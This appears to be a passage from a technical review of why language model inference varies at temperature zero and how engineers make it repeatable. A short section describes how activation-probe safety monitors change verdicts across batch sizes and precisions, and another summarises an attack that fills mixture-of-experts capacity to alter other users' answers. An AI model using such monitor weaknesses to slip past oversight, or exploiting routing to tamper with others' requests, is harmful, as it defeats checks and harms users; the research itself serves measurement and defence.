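Fu and colleagues ran each of ten questions 50 times in BF16, alongside other questions in batches of 2 to 16. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. About 90% of the probabilities they recorded varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The 90% figure is limited evidence of stability, because they recorded the ten most probable tokens at every step and most of those had almost no chance of being chosen. Probabilities between about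 10% and 90% varied much more than those near 0 or 100%.

The variation was similar in all four models, on all four chips, and in versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that if one model's answers are less stable than another's, it is probably because its top tokens more often have nearly equal probabilities or because it writes longer answers, rather than because its arithmetic is noisier.

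Fu and colleagues propose estimating this risk from a single run by recording the probabilities and looking for steps where the leading tokens have similar probabilities. They don't test how well this predicts changes in the text. The method also couldn't show whether a changed token affects the final answer, since replacing "the" with "that" may leave the answer the same.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their findings on batch size seem to disagree. Fu and colleagues repeated the same question on one GPU and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU types and counts at each batch size and found less variation in larger batches.

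Small changes in probability also affect sampling with a fixed seed. Suppose only "know" and "have" are possible, and the probability of "know" falls from 53.1% to 50%. The same random draw then selects a different word in 3.1% of cases. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* expresses the noise at temperature zero as an equivalent temperature, called the background temperature. This would let users compare systems on one scale. However, rounding can change which token is most likely, while sampling at a low temperature keeps the tokens in the same order of probability.

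### Monitors that read a model's activations

Some AI companies monitor their models with activation probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers (its activations) as input instead of its text. A probe might check for signs of deception or misuse. Developers usually train a probe under one set of conditions, then run it at whatever batch size and precision the serving software uses.

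Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, then tested each under other batch sizes and number formats. In BF16, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1% of their size, roughly eight times as much as in FP16. This matches the factor of 2³ expected from FP16's three extra fraction bits. Gemma-3-4B produced no usable results in FP16 because its activations exceeded that format's range, which is much smaller than BF16's.

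The probes were much less sensitive to changes in configuration than the models' choice of tokens was. The table shows how often a probe's result for the same text changed between two configurations.

| Where the probe reads | All texts | Generated tokens matched | Generated tokens differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
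| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, when both runs had read the same text, about one in 1,300 of the probe's verdicts changed between runs. After the models had generated 20 tokens, verdicts changed often only where the two runs had generated different tokens, so the instability came from the probe's input rather than the probe.

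Most of these changes were not visible in the accuracy scores. At the twentieth token, accuracy differed between configurations by an average of 0.31 points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. A team that wants to know whether its monitor would flag the same conversation twice should compare individual verdicts.

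These were fairly easy tasks with only two possible labels. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive, because they work on harder cases and must keep false alarms rare. For a probe that reads generated text, Khatri suggests either making the generation repeatable or passing the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions. The second method would make repeated checks of the same text agree, but another run could still generate a different text.

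### When averages change too

Token flips mainly change individual answers, so they matter to someone who acts on one answer, such as a moderator deciding whether to remove a post, and much less to someone who needs an average over thousands of texts. Averages can still move by several points on a small test such as AIME.

Flips that cancel out in an average can still affect other statistics. Suppose a researcher uses a language model to label company reports as optimistic or pessimistic, then tests whether optimism predicts profits. Random labelling errors usually pull the estimated relationship towards zero, even if the share of optimistic reports stays the same.

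The choice of model can affect answers much more than rounding does, and averaging repeated runs of one model doesn't remove that effect. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that different models gave to the same company transcripts. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.52, and only about a third of the variation in a typical score came from the text. The paper recommends checking results with a second model and, where possible, averaging over models from several providers.

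Even when a model's text is perfectly repeatable, results can also change with the rules for turning that text into data. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) varies only these rules, using a fixed set of stored responses about companies' financial disclosures. Counting more sections and labels raised the measured share of disclosures reporting a current or past shock from 34% to 89% in one configuration. It also reversed the sign of an estimated relationship between this measure and trouble meeting loan conditions in all four configurations, although the change was statistically detectable in only two.

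### What researchers should report

Researchers increasingly use language models as measuring instruments, for example to classify documents or extract facts. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat the outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. Besides sampling and rounding, they list two other sources of variation: unannounced model updates and expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its parts. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible with a company's hosted model. Running a downloadable model gives more control, but the result still depends on the hardware and software.

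One of the co-authors, the economist Lars Vilhuber, checks the reproducibility of papers for an economics society. Vilhuber, in *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, recommends recording:

- the exact model version, never just "latest"
- the full prompts and the model's intermediate responses
- the temperature, any seeds and other settings
- the code, software versions and hardware
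- logs of the runs and what they cost

The stored responses are especially valuable because, if a provider withdraws a model, others can still repeat the analysis exactly from the responses onwards. *From Prompt to Variable* adds to the list the rules for accepting and labelling responses, and warns that a failed extraction is missing data, not evidence that the document lacked the information.

Recording a setting doesn't guarantee that the service used it. According to tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), some services accept a seed and discard it without warning, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature other than the default. A simple way to find out how much the answers vary is to send the same request several times.

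A guideline for political and social scientists, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), also calls for the date of access and for repeated runs, with more runs where the results vary more. Under the guideline, researchers set margins for a successful replication in advance, such as two standard deviations around the original average, so the replication doesn't have to produce identical labels. If the original runs averaged 82% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a replication that scored 80% would succeed.

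This rule makes noisy results easier to replicate, because a larger standard deviation gives a wider margin. The guideline partly addresses this by recommending similar margins for the spread, disagreement on individual items and the results of later analyses. A reader still has to judge whether the original measurement was precise enough to be useful.

Many papers omit even the basic settings. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 10 of 32 software engineering papers using language models reported their generation settings in 2023, and 52 of 90 did in 2025. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn also note in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) that few benchmark studies quantify their uncertainty.

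## Finding the cause of the variation in language model inference

If a server gives two answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, it must have done different arithmetic. The usual explanation is that the server processes each prompt together with other people's requests, which changes how it groups the numbers it adds. Until September 2025, most explanations instead blamed GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Caching, expert routing, hardware and model updates can also change an answer, and each needs a different remedy.

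### The thread-timing explanation

Races between threads make some training operations nondeterministic, and they seemed to explain the variation in inference too. An answer in the OpenAI user forum thread *A question on determinism* attributes the variation to floating-point calculations on GPUs combined with near-ties between tokens. Yuan and colleagues go further and write that thread scheduling determines the order in which a GPU adds up attention scores. Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, had "like many others" believed this explanation too.

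In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines called this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and argued that it misses the main cause. His test multiplies two 2,048-by-2,048 BF16 matrices, repeats the multiplication 1,000 times and compares each result with the first. All the results are bitwise identical, even though the GPU rounds numbers and runs many threads in parallel. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds, so the order in which threads finish can't change its sums.

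Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested kernels that split a sum and combine the parts either with atomic adds or in a fixed order. They ran each version 50 times on each combination of six matrix shapes and three GPU models. With atomic adds, 15 of the 18 combinations gave a different result on every run, and the other three gave the same result every time. With a fixed order, all 18 gave the same result on every run and the kernel was typically about 4% faster, so kernel programmers have little reason to accept the variation that atomic adds cause.

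Experiments on complete servers show more directly that inference avoids it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes 80 episodes in which a language model uses software tools to complete a task over several turns. The server used ordinary kernels, handled one request at a time and didn't reuse earlier work. Each episode ran twice in each of ten configurations, and none of the 800 repeats differed from the first run. Even the recorded probabilities of all 277,280 tokens were identical. A race in the forward pass would almost certainly have changed some of them.

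### Four statements that are all true

Thinking Machines sums up the problem in four statements that seem to contradict one another:

1. Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic.
2. Every kernel in a language model's forward pass is deterministic.
3. The forward pass of a whole inference server can also be called deterministic.
4. The people who use that server still get nondeterministic results.

The first two are compatible because the nondeterministic kernels perform other operations, such as the backward pass of attention. The last two are compatible because the server's "input" is the full set of requests that it processes together, whereas a user's is a single prompt. The same set of requests always produces the same answers.

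The answer can be written as y = f(x, s), where x is the user's prompt and s is everything else that can affect the calculation, including the other requests. f is deterministic, but the user controls only x, and sees nondeterminism if s changes unpredictably and f depends on it. An engineer can fix the problem by holding s constant or by making f independent of it.

This problem isn't specific to GPUs. Zhuang and colleagues found that training on TPUs didn't vary once they fixed the seeds, but a language model served from TPUs can still give different answers as the number of users changes.

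### How other requests change a sum

Thinking Machines demonstrates the effect with a program that multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix and keeps the first row of the result. The program then multiplies only the first row of the first matrix by the second matrix. The two results should be equal, but they differ by up to 1,669.25. Running the program again gives exactly the same difference, so a race condition is not the cause.

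The difference looks enormous because the test uses large numbers that nearly cancel. When they are added in order, the running total reaches about one billion, then falls back to at most 1.7 million. Near one billion, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, so each addition can introduce a large rounding error.

Cooper and colleagues found the same effect with matrix shapes from real models. Using NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, they compared a row computed alone with the same row computed in batches of up to 64. The bits differed at 11 of the 12 batch sizes for every shape and GPU tested. The exception was presumably a batch size of one, which compares the row with itself.

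The bits change because kernels are designed to keep the whole GPU busy. A kernel divides the output matrix into tiles and gives each tile to a block of threads. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, but a large GPU has more than 100 multiprocessors, so the kernel may split every sum in half to make 128 pieces of work. With 2,048 rows there are already 128 tiles, so the kernel can leave the sums whole. The sums for the first row contain the same numbers in both cases, but the kernel groups them differently. It may also use different hardware instructions for small batches, which can add numbers in a different order.

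Attention kernels can also divide their sums differently depending on the batch size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from real code in which the batch size determines the number of splits, and therefore which stored tokens each part adds up.

Fixing the maximum batch size doesn't solve this, because requests still join and leave the batch. Cooper and colleagues used a batch size of 32 and repeated their tests on the same GPU with different seeds, which greedy decoding ignores. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, 6% to 25% of the paired answers differed. The two combinations with no variation both used the AIME mathematics test, whose 30 problems fit into one batch of 32, so the batches were probably the same every time. But a third model did vary on that test, so this can't be the whole explanation.

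In an experiment by Thinking Machines, 1,000 requests with the same prompt produced 80 different answers from a large Qwen model at temperature zero. With batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result in any batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels also contain no atomic adds, so this experiment alone can't rule out a race between threads as the cause of the variation. But ordinary kernels also gave perfectly repeatable results when *Same Request, Different Answer* tested them on one request at a time, so thread timing can explain little of the variation.

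The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, had already reached a similar conclusion. SGLang's *Troubleshooting and Frequently Asked Questions* attributes about 95% of the variation to changing batch sizes and the rest to prefix caching. It mentions a deterministic mode only as a possible addition, so it must be older than LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced that mode. The announcement came within two weeks of the Thinking Machines article and cites it for the claim that batch size is the largest source of variation. In January 2026, Fu and colleagues still listed thread scheduling, the older explanation, as a cause, although the factor they varied on each GPU was the batch.

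### Prefix caching

Answers can vary even on a server with only one user. Attention uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the server stores them. With prefix caching, it also reuses them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. This saves a lot of computation for agents, which are programs that use a language model in many steps and send it the whole transcript each time.

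Reusing stored tokens can change how the server groups its sums. Thinking Machines gives the example of an attention kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. If it computes 128 tokens from scratch, it needs four blocks. If 80 of them are already stored and the kernel handles stored and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48, which makes five partial sums instead of four.

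*Same Request, Different Answer* measures how often caching affects the output by varying only the cache setting. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the llama.cpp server, caching changed 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with weights compressed to about four bits. A larger experiment with ten random episode orders gave 37.4% and 82.5%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in three model families, where turning on prefix caching changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts.

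Compressed weights could make the effect stronger by creating more near-ties between tokens or by producing larger rounding differences. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common with three-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, but caching changed the gap between the two leading tokens 4.9 times as much with the three-bit weights. The kernels for compressed weights cause most of the increase. Converting the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and running them on the ordinary kernels reduced the share of changed episodes from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5%.

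Caching can change a model's answers, but it does so repeatably. In another test, the server answered 100 mathematics questions twice with caching and twice without, starting from a known cache state each time. Every repeat matched in all 12 sessions, but the cached and uncached answers differed on 2 questions with 16-bit weights and on 43 with 4-bit weights. The state of the cache is therefore part of s, as are the other requests.

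A server may also have more than one cache. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second one that stores whole conversations. Repeating the four-bit episodes with prefix caching changed 31 of 80 when this second cache was on and 1 of 80 when it was off.

These results don't contradict SGLang's estimate that caching causes only about 5% of the variation. SGLang doesn't explain how it got that figure, and the share must depend on how people use the server. On a busy chat service, the batch changes constantly, but an agent on a private server may send the only requests and reuse most of its prompt at every step. In that case, caching could cause all of the variation.

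### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In 2023, some users suspected that this design explained why GPT-4's output varied at temperature zero. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set to 0* considers it especially plausible that the order of sums changes and that tokens from different requests compete for the same experts. Such competition would make the model deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single request. Users couldn't check because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's design.

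Tokens in a batch can compete for places if each expert accepts only a limited number of them. For example, if an expert has room for two tokens and the router assigns places in order, a third token meant for that expert is sent to another one or skipped. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker could deliberately fill an expert to change the answer to someone else's request. The last request in the batch is the most vulnerable. The attack failed when the target came first, although even the first request can be affected if each token goes to several experts.

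This mechanism would change the result even in exact arithmetic, because different weights process the token, so higher precision wouldn't help. If the experts have no capacity limit, other requests can affect the routing only through rounding, when two experts' routing scores are nearly tied.

There is little evidence on how much routing contributes. When Atil and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, gave the least consistent final answers across runs on seven of the eight tasks. But it was also often the least accurate model, and less accurate models tended to be less consistent. On two of the tasks, Llama-3-70B, which has no separate experts, didn't give the same text in all ten runs for any question, so large variation can occur without expert routing. The conjecture about GPT-4 remains unconfirmed.

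### Different hardware, models and prompts

A request processed alone and without caching can still give different results on two kinds of GPU. Cooper and colleagues compared the A100, L40S and H100 using the same software. Between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, had different answers on at least two of the three GPUs.

Different GPU models can give different results, partly because software may choose how to split a sum based on the number of multiprocessors, which is 108 on the A100, 142 on the L40S and 114 on the H100. For one multiplication, a common rule divided each sum into 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. The circuits that multiply matrices also round differently between GPU generations. If a provider uses several kinds of GPU, a user's answer may therefore depend on which machine is free.

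The number of GPUs also affects the results. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of a layer's matrices, and the server adds up their partial results. Two GPUs group the terms differently from four. Yuan and colleagues tested both two and four GPUs in their 12 configurations, but they also varied GPU type and batch size, so the overall spread they report doesn't show the effect of GPU count alone.

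Sometimes the answers change because the provider has replaced the model without announcing it. Rounding noise tends to keep producing the same few answers, while a new model may never give the old answers again. Users of a hosted model can send it a fixed set of prompts every day and look for a lasting change in the answers. But a change of hardware or serving software might look the same.

The prompt may also have changed without the user noticing. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When tests by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, the change of date alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different answers on different GPUs. They fixed the date for all their published results.

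### Changing one condition at a time

A developer who controls the server can separate these causes. Before any test, they can compare the exact token IDs that reach the model, to rule out a changed date or system prompt. The baseline is one GPU, temperature zero, no caching and one request at a time. Each test changes one of these conditions and then restores it.

| Test | Change from the baseline | What a different result suggests |
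|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; repeat the request, then restart the server and repeat it again | A race between threads, or autotuning if results change only after a restart |
| 2 | Add a fixed set of other requests, then vary how many | Dependence on batch size |
| 3 | Change the text of the other requests, but not their number or length | Limited expert capacity |
| 4 | Turn on prefix caching and send the request to an empty cache, then a full one | Dependence on cached work |
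| 5 | Use another GPU model, then more GPUs | Dependence on hardware |

The tests should run in this order because the later ones are hard to interpret if the baseline varies. In the second test, each batch should also run several times. If the results match within each batch size but differ between sizes, batch size is the cause. If they differ even when the whole batch is identical, there may be a race condition. The third test is needed only for mixture-of-experts models. It should use only the first generated token, because some requests may finish early and change the batch for later tokens.

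All of these tests should compare token probabilities as well as text. After testing each condition alone, the developer should test them together, as in normal use, because they can affect each other. For example, caching reduces the number of tokens that the server processes together.

The developer also has to check that each setting took effect. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cache intact. The experimenters noticed because the server also reported how many tokens it had reused. The version they tested of vLLM, another widely used serving program, left that number blank even when caching was working, so they had to check its log.

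Conditions are easier to keep constant when the developer submits all the requests at once than on a live server. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *Two different runs give different answers* recommends a fixed seed, the same hardware and software version, and turning off multiprocessing. It adds that even with these settings, exact repetition is possible only in offline mode, where no outside requests arrive.

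Users of a hosted model can't create this baseline. They can repeat a request at quiet and busy times and, if the provider reports how many tokens came from the cache, compare answers that used the cache with answers that didn't. These comparisons can only suggest a cause, because the provider may change several conditions at once.

### What came from research on training

Some papers on inference build on earlier work about training and scientific computing. Fu et al. and Cooper et al. both cite Shanmugavelu et al. on floating-point non-associativity. Fu et al. also cite a study in which repeated training of the same image network produced different weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says that the variation Atil et al. measured at temperature zero echoes "earlier findings in training-time reproducibility", and cites Zhuang et al. and Chen et al.

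Researchers in both fields also change one factor at a time. Summers and Dinneen did this to compare sources of randomness in training, and Cooper and colleagues did it to test the rules behind their kernels. This is a standard way to run experiments, so its use in both fields doesn't show that researchers in one learned it from the other. Cooper and colleagues cite Zhuang and colleagues only as background on variability.

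Training research had also shown that fixed seeds aren't enough to make results identical, but not everyone applied this to inference. Yuan and colleagues warn that neither seeds nor PyTorch's deterministic settings guarantee identical answers. Seeds don't control the order in which GPUs add their partial results, and that order affects rounding. Atil and colleagues are therefore wrong about rounding differences when they write that setting seeds can eliminate the randomness from using several GPUs.

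Research on inference showed that the race between atomic adds that causes variation in training need not be the cause in inference. The findings about training still hold, because the backward pass often does use atomic adds. Training results can also depend on batch size, but the training program controls its batches and can repeat them exactly, while the batches on a shared server depend on what other people send. PyTorch's page on numerical accuracy had warned in 2021 that a calculation can give different bits inside a larger batch. He's contribution was to connect this effect with the changing load on a server.

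This also explains why PyTorch's deterministic setting, which is useful in training, doesn't make a shared server's outputs repeatable. The setting removes races between threads, but the outputs still depend on the batch.

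## Making language model inference repeatable

Engineers can stop the other requests in a batch from changing an answer by making every kernel always group its sums the same way, by always giving the kernels a batch of the same shape, or by checking the tokens after generating them. They can also make rounding less likely to change the text by using more precise arithmetic or by training the model to have fewer near-ties between candidate tokens.

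### How batch-invariant kernels work

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how batch invariance can make a kernel less efficient. In it, a GPU with two multiprocessors adds up the four numbers in each row of a batch. If there is only one row, an ordinary kernel splits it between the multiprocessors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each multiprocessor takes two whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d for each. A batch-invariant kernel must use the same grouping in both cases, so it either always splits rows, which adds unnecessary work on the large batch, or never splits them, which leaves one multiprocessor idle on the small one.

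Operations that treat each number separately are already batch-invariant, so only operations that compute sums need new kernels. In a language model, these are mainly normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a token's numbers by their root mean square, √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d), which requires one sum per token. A kernel can give each token its own block of threads when there are many tokens, but an ordinary kernel may split each sum among several blocks when there are only a few. Thinking Machines' kernel always keeps a token's sum in one block. Its developers accept the lost speed because small batches finish quickly anyway. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that this kernel was up to 50% slower than the standard one, but normalisation takes up little of the total time. Zhao and colleagues measured an increase of only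 0.2 milliseconds in one generation step of a 235-billion-weight Qwen model.

For matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernel uses the same tile size and hardware instructions for every batch. It also never splits a sum into parts, as an ordinary library may do for small batches. The weight matrices in language models are usually wide enough to keep the GPU busy without splitting, and Thinking Machines reports a performance loss of about 20% compared with cuBLAS.

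Others have measured much larger slowdowns. With a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues found that the same kernels reached 194 trillion operations per second, 63% less than the 527 trillion cuBLAS reached. Zhao and colleagues found slowdowns of up to 36 times for multiplications with very long sums.

Much of this loss seems avoidable. Gond and colleagues attribute it partly to the kernels not using some hardware features. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used faster batch-invariant kernels for matrix multiplication and communication in an otherwise ordinary server, and GPU time per token rose by only 0.6% to 2.8%.

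Batch-invariant attention first writes new keys and values into the cache, then reads all keys and values from there in the same layout, instead of processing the stored and new ones separately.

The second change is to how the kernel divides a long text among blocks of threads. Ordinary kernels choose the number of parts based on the batch size. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part, so with 256-token parts, it always divides a 1,000-token text into parts of 256, 256, 256 and 232. Fixing the number of parts at four wouldn't be enough, because the first boundary would fall after token 250 in a 1,000-token text and after token 300 in a 1,200-token text. A token's result would then depend on how much of the text the server processed at once.

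When a layer of a large model is split across several GPUs, the common ring method adds their results in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. Adding them in a tree with fixed settings removes this dependence. In mixture-of-experts models, the ordinary kernel looks up its settings by the number of tokens in the batch, so a deterministic server has to use the same settings for every batch.

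### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines tested its kernels by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the 235-billion-weight Qwen model 1,000 times and generating 1,000 tokens for each answer. With ordinary kernels, the model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token. With Thinking Machines' kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

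The test used only one prompt and one model, but it generated a million tokens, so any remaining difference would have had many chances to appear. Thinking Machines also released the kernels, with an example that runs the smaller Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM (Willison, 2025).

### What vLLM and SGLang offer

vLLM and SGLang now have batch-invariant modes, enabled with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` in vLLM and `--enable-deterministic-inference` in SGLang. LMSYS states that SGLang's mode works with prefix caching, long prompts processed in pieces, and random sampling.

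vLLM now supports batch invariance on more hardware. An older edition of its *Batch Invariance* page listed an NVIDIA H- or B-series GPU as a requirement. The current page also lists NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel's GPUs. vLLM supports some of Huawei's Ascend chips through a separate library.

Turning on the setting doesn't guarantee it will work on a particular machine. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first version of the setting with several small models, and none of them was batch-invariant. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model the setting's developers had used. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that compares processing four tokens at a time with processing one. With the setting on, the test passed on other hardware but sometimes failed on L4 GPUs.

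A test can also pass by luck. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model with ordinary kernels and measured the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens. Batching changed this gap at more than half of the positions in 256-token texts, but at none in 512-token texts. In 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap but a batch of 32 did not. A useful test therefore varies both batch size and text length.

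Xin and colleagues ran a broader test that also varied the other requests, the request's position in the batch and the amount of cached text. They compared the token probabilities bit for bit. The deterministic modes of both programs passed every check on two large models, while the ordinary modes failed several.

Measurements of the cost vary widely:

| Measured by | System | Measure | Compared with ordinary inference |
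|---|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | Throughput, all requests submitted at once | 24% to 36% lower |
| Gond and colleagues | Same, 12 to 18 requests per second | Median time per request | 2.2 to 3.7 times as long |
| Xin and colleagues | Newer SGLang, same model and request rates | Median time per request | 1.39 to 1.49 times as long |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two larger models on four GPUs | Time per generated token | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long |
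| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, same two models | Time per generated token | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels, three large models | Throughput | Up to 74% lower |

The largest figures partly reflect time spent waiting in queues. If a slower server can't keep up with incoming requests, they wait longer and longer, so the delay grows much more than the computing time. On five multi-GPU setups, a single generation step took 1.36 to 2 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its ordinary mode.

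SGLang's mode has also become faster. Xin and colleagues found that it ran 1.76 times as fast on the 2026 version they tested as on the older one Gond and colleagues used. This probably explains much of the difference between the second and third rows, although the GPUs also differed slightly.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Many fast kernels are batch-invariant as long as their settings stay fixed. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are slow largely because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. For example, neither mode splits the attention computation, which leaves much of the GPU idle when processing a few requests with long texts.

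Detent keeps the fast kernels and changes only how the server chooses among them. It treats the selection code as a graph and finds the smallest set of values that, when replaced with constants, blocks every path from the batch to the choice of kernel. Llama-3.1-70B needed six constants, and a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model needed nine. Detent then spends 10 to 19 minutes measuring which constants are fastest for the expected traffic.

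The results were bitwise identical in all the batch tests, and each token took only 4% to 17% longer than in ordinary inference. But the server can't adjust the constants as traffic changes without also changing the answers. In the worst case, constants tuned for short chats made a workload of long documents take 4.17 times as long per token as constants tuned for that workload, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds.

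Engineers can also keep the batch shape constant without changing the choice of kernels. For a given batch shape, most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in the batch, a property that Zhao and colleagues call position invariance. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt by itself. During generation, it fills the batch with dummy requests up to the maximum size, 256 in their tests. It still needs a fixed order for sums across GPUs, and it can't split the attention computation during generation.

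In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. Padding wastes more computation when there are fewer requests, and prompts have to wait for one another.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by processing prompts together in rows of fixed width. This added only 0.5% to 0.8% to the latency of ordinary batching in PyTorch. Requests took less than half as long as in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but the tests used fixed groups of requests and didn't measure queues. The guarantee is also narrower, because the number of requests in the batch must stay the same, although the other requests may change in content and length.

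A constant shape helps only if the kernels give the same result each time they run on the same input. Qi and colleagues found that the default cuDNN attention kernel on an H100 gave different results across repeated runs of a single prompt processed alone. In one case, a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to change the chosen token. Turning off that kernel made every repeat identical.

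### Checking tokens after generating them

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured this with 11 requests in SGLang. The server generated 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one request needed determinism, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell by 56%, to about 415. With LLM-42, which checks tokens only for the requests that need determinism, the rate was 911.

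LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary kernels, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size. Suppose it has one confirmed token and generates three more. A verification pass processes these four tokens together and computes the token that should follow each. If all three new tokens match, LLM-42 accepts them, along with a fourth from the verification pass. If the second doesn't match, it keeps the first, replaces the second with the verified token, discards the third and continues from there. Every pass confirms at least one token.

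LLM-42 also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the verification pass. The two sets may differ in their last bits even if the tokens match, and those differences could change a later token.

Verifying tokens in large groups uses the GPU efficiently, but one mismatch can force the server to discard many tokens. LLM-42 had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46.4% with groups of 256. It therefore verifies small groups from several requests in the same pass.

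This approach is most attractive when few requests need determinism. Its verification pass briefly stops all requests, and the prototype can't reuse cached prompts. Batch-invariant modes, the main alternative, have also become faster. When Xin and colleagues ran LLM-42 on newer software, its median time per request was at least 15% longer than Detent's, even though LLM-42 made only 2% of requests deterministic while Detent made all of them deterministic. LLM-42 was slightly faster when all the requests had long prompts and were submitted at once, and no more than 20% of them needed determinism.

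Most verification is redundant because batching changes few tokens. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed the next token at only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting steps only up to the first difference in each answer. Their system verifies a token only if its score leads the runner-up's by less than a threshold.

If batching changes any score by at most ε, only leads smaller than 2ε can disappear. But the true maximum of ε is unknown. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest change in a set of test prompts was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of 1.81. With a threshold of 2, 1.7% of answers still differed. Chu and colleagues therefore raised the threshold until every answer in their tests matched:

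| Model | Threshold | Steps verified | Extra time | Extra time with LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

For the DeepSeek model, MarginGate took longer than verifying everything, partly because the prototype has to restart generation after each correction. Some of the model's answers still differed at a threshold of 8, where the leading token is about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up, a gap that is hard to call a near-tie.

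MarginGate offers a weaker guarantee than LLM-42 because a new prompt could contain a larger change than any in the calibration tests. MarginGate also corrects the stored keys and values only when a token changes, so it is designed to produce identical text rather than identical bits.

### Higher precision and different GPUs

Yuan and colleagues, who recommended FP32 for single greedy runs, also developed a variant called LayerCast that uses 34% less memory than storing everything in FP32. It stores most weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it.

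LayerCast lets the order of sums vary but makes the resulting rounding differences so small that they rarely change a token. When Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU, at least 31% of problems had different answers with ordinary BF16. With LayerCast, the share was zero in seven of the 12 combinations of model and test and at most 0.51% in the others.

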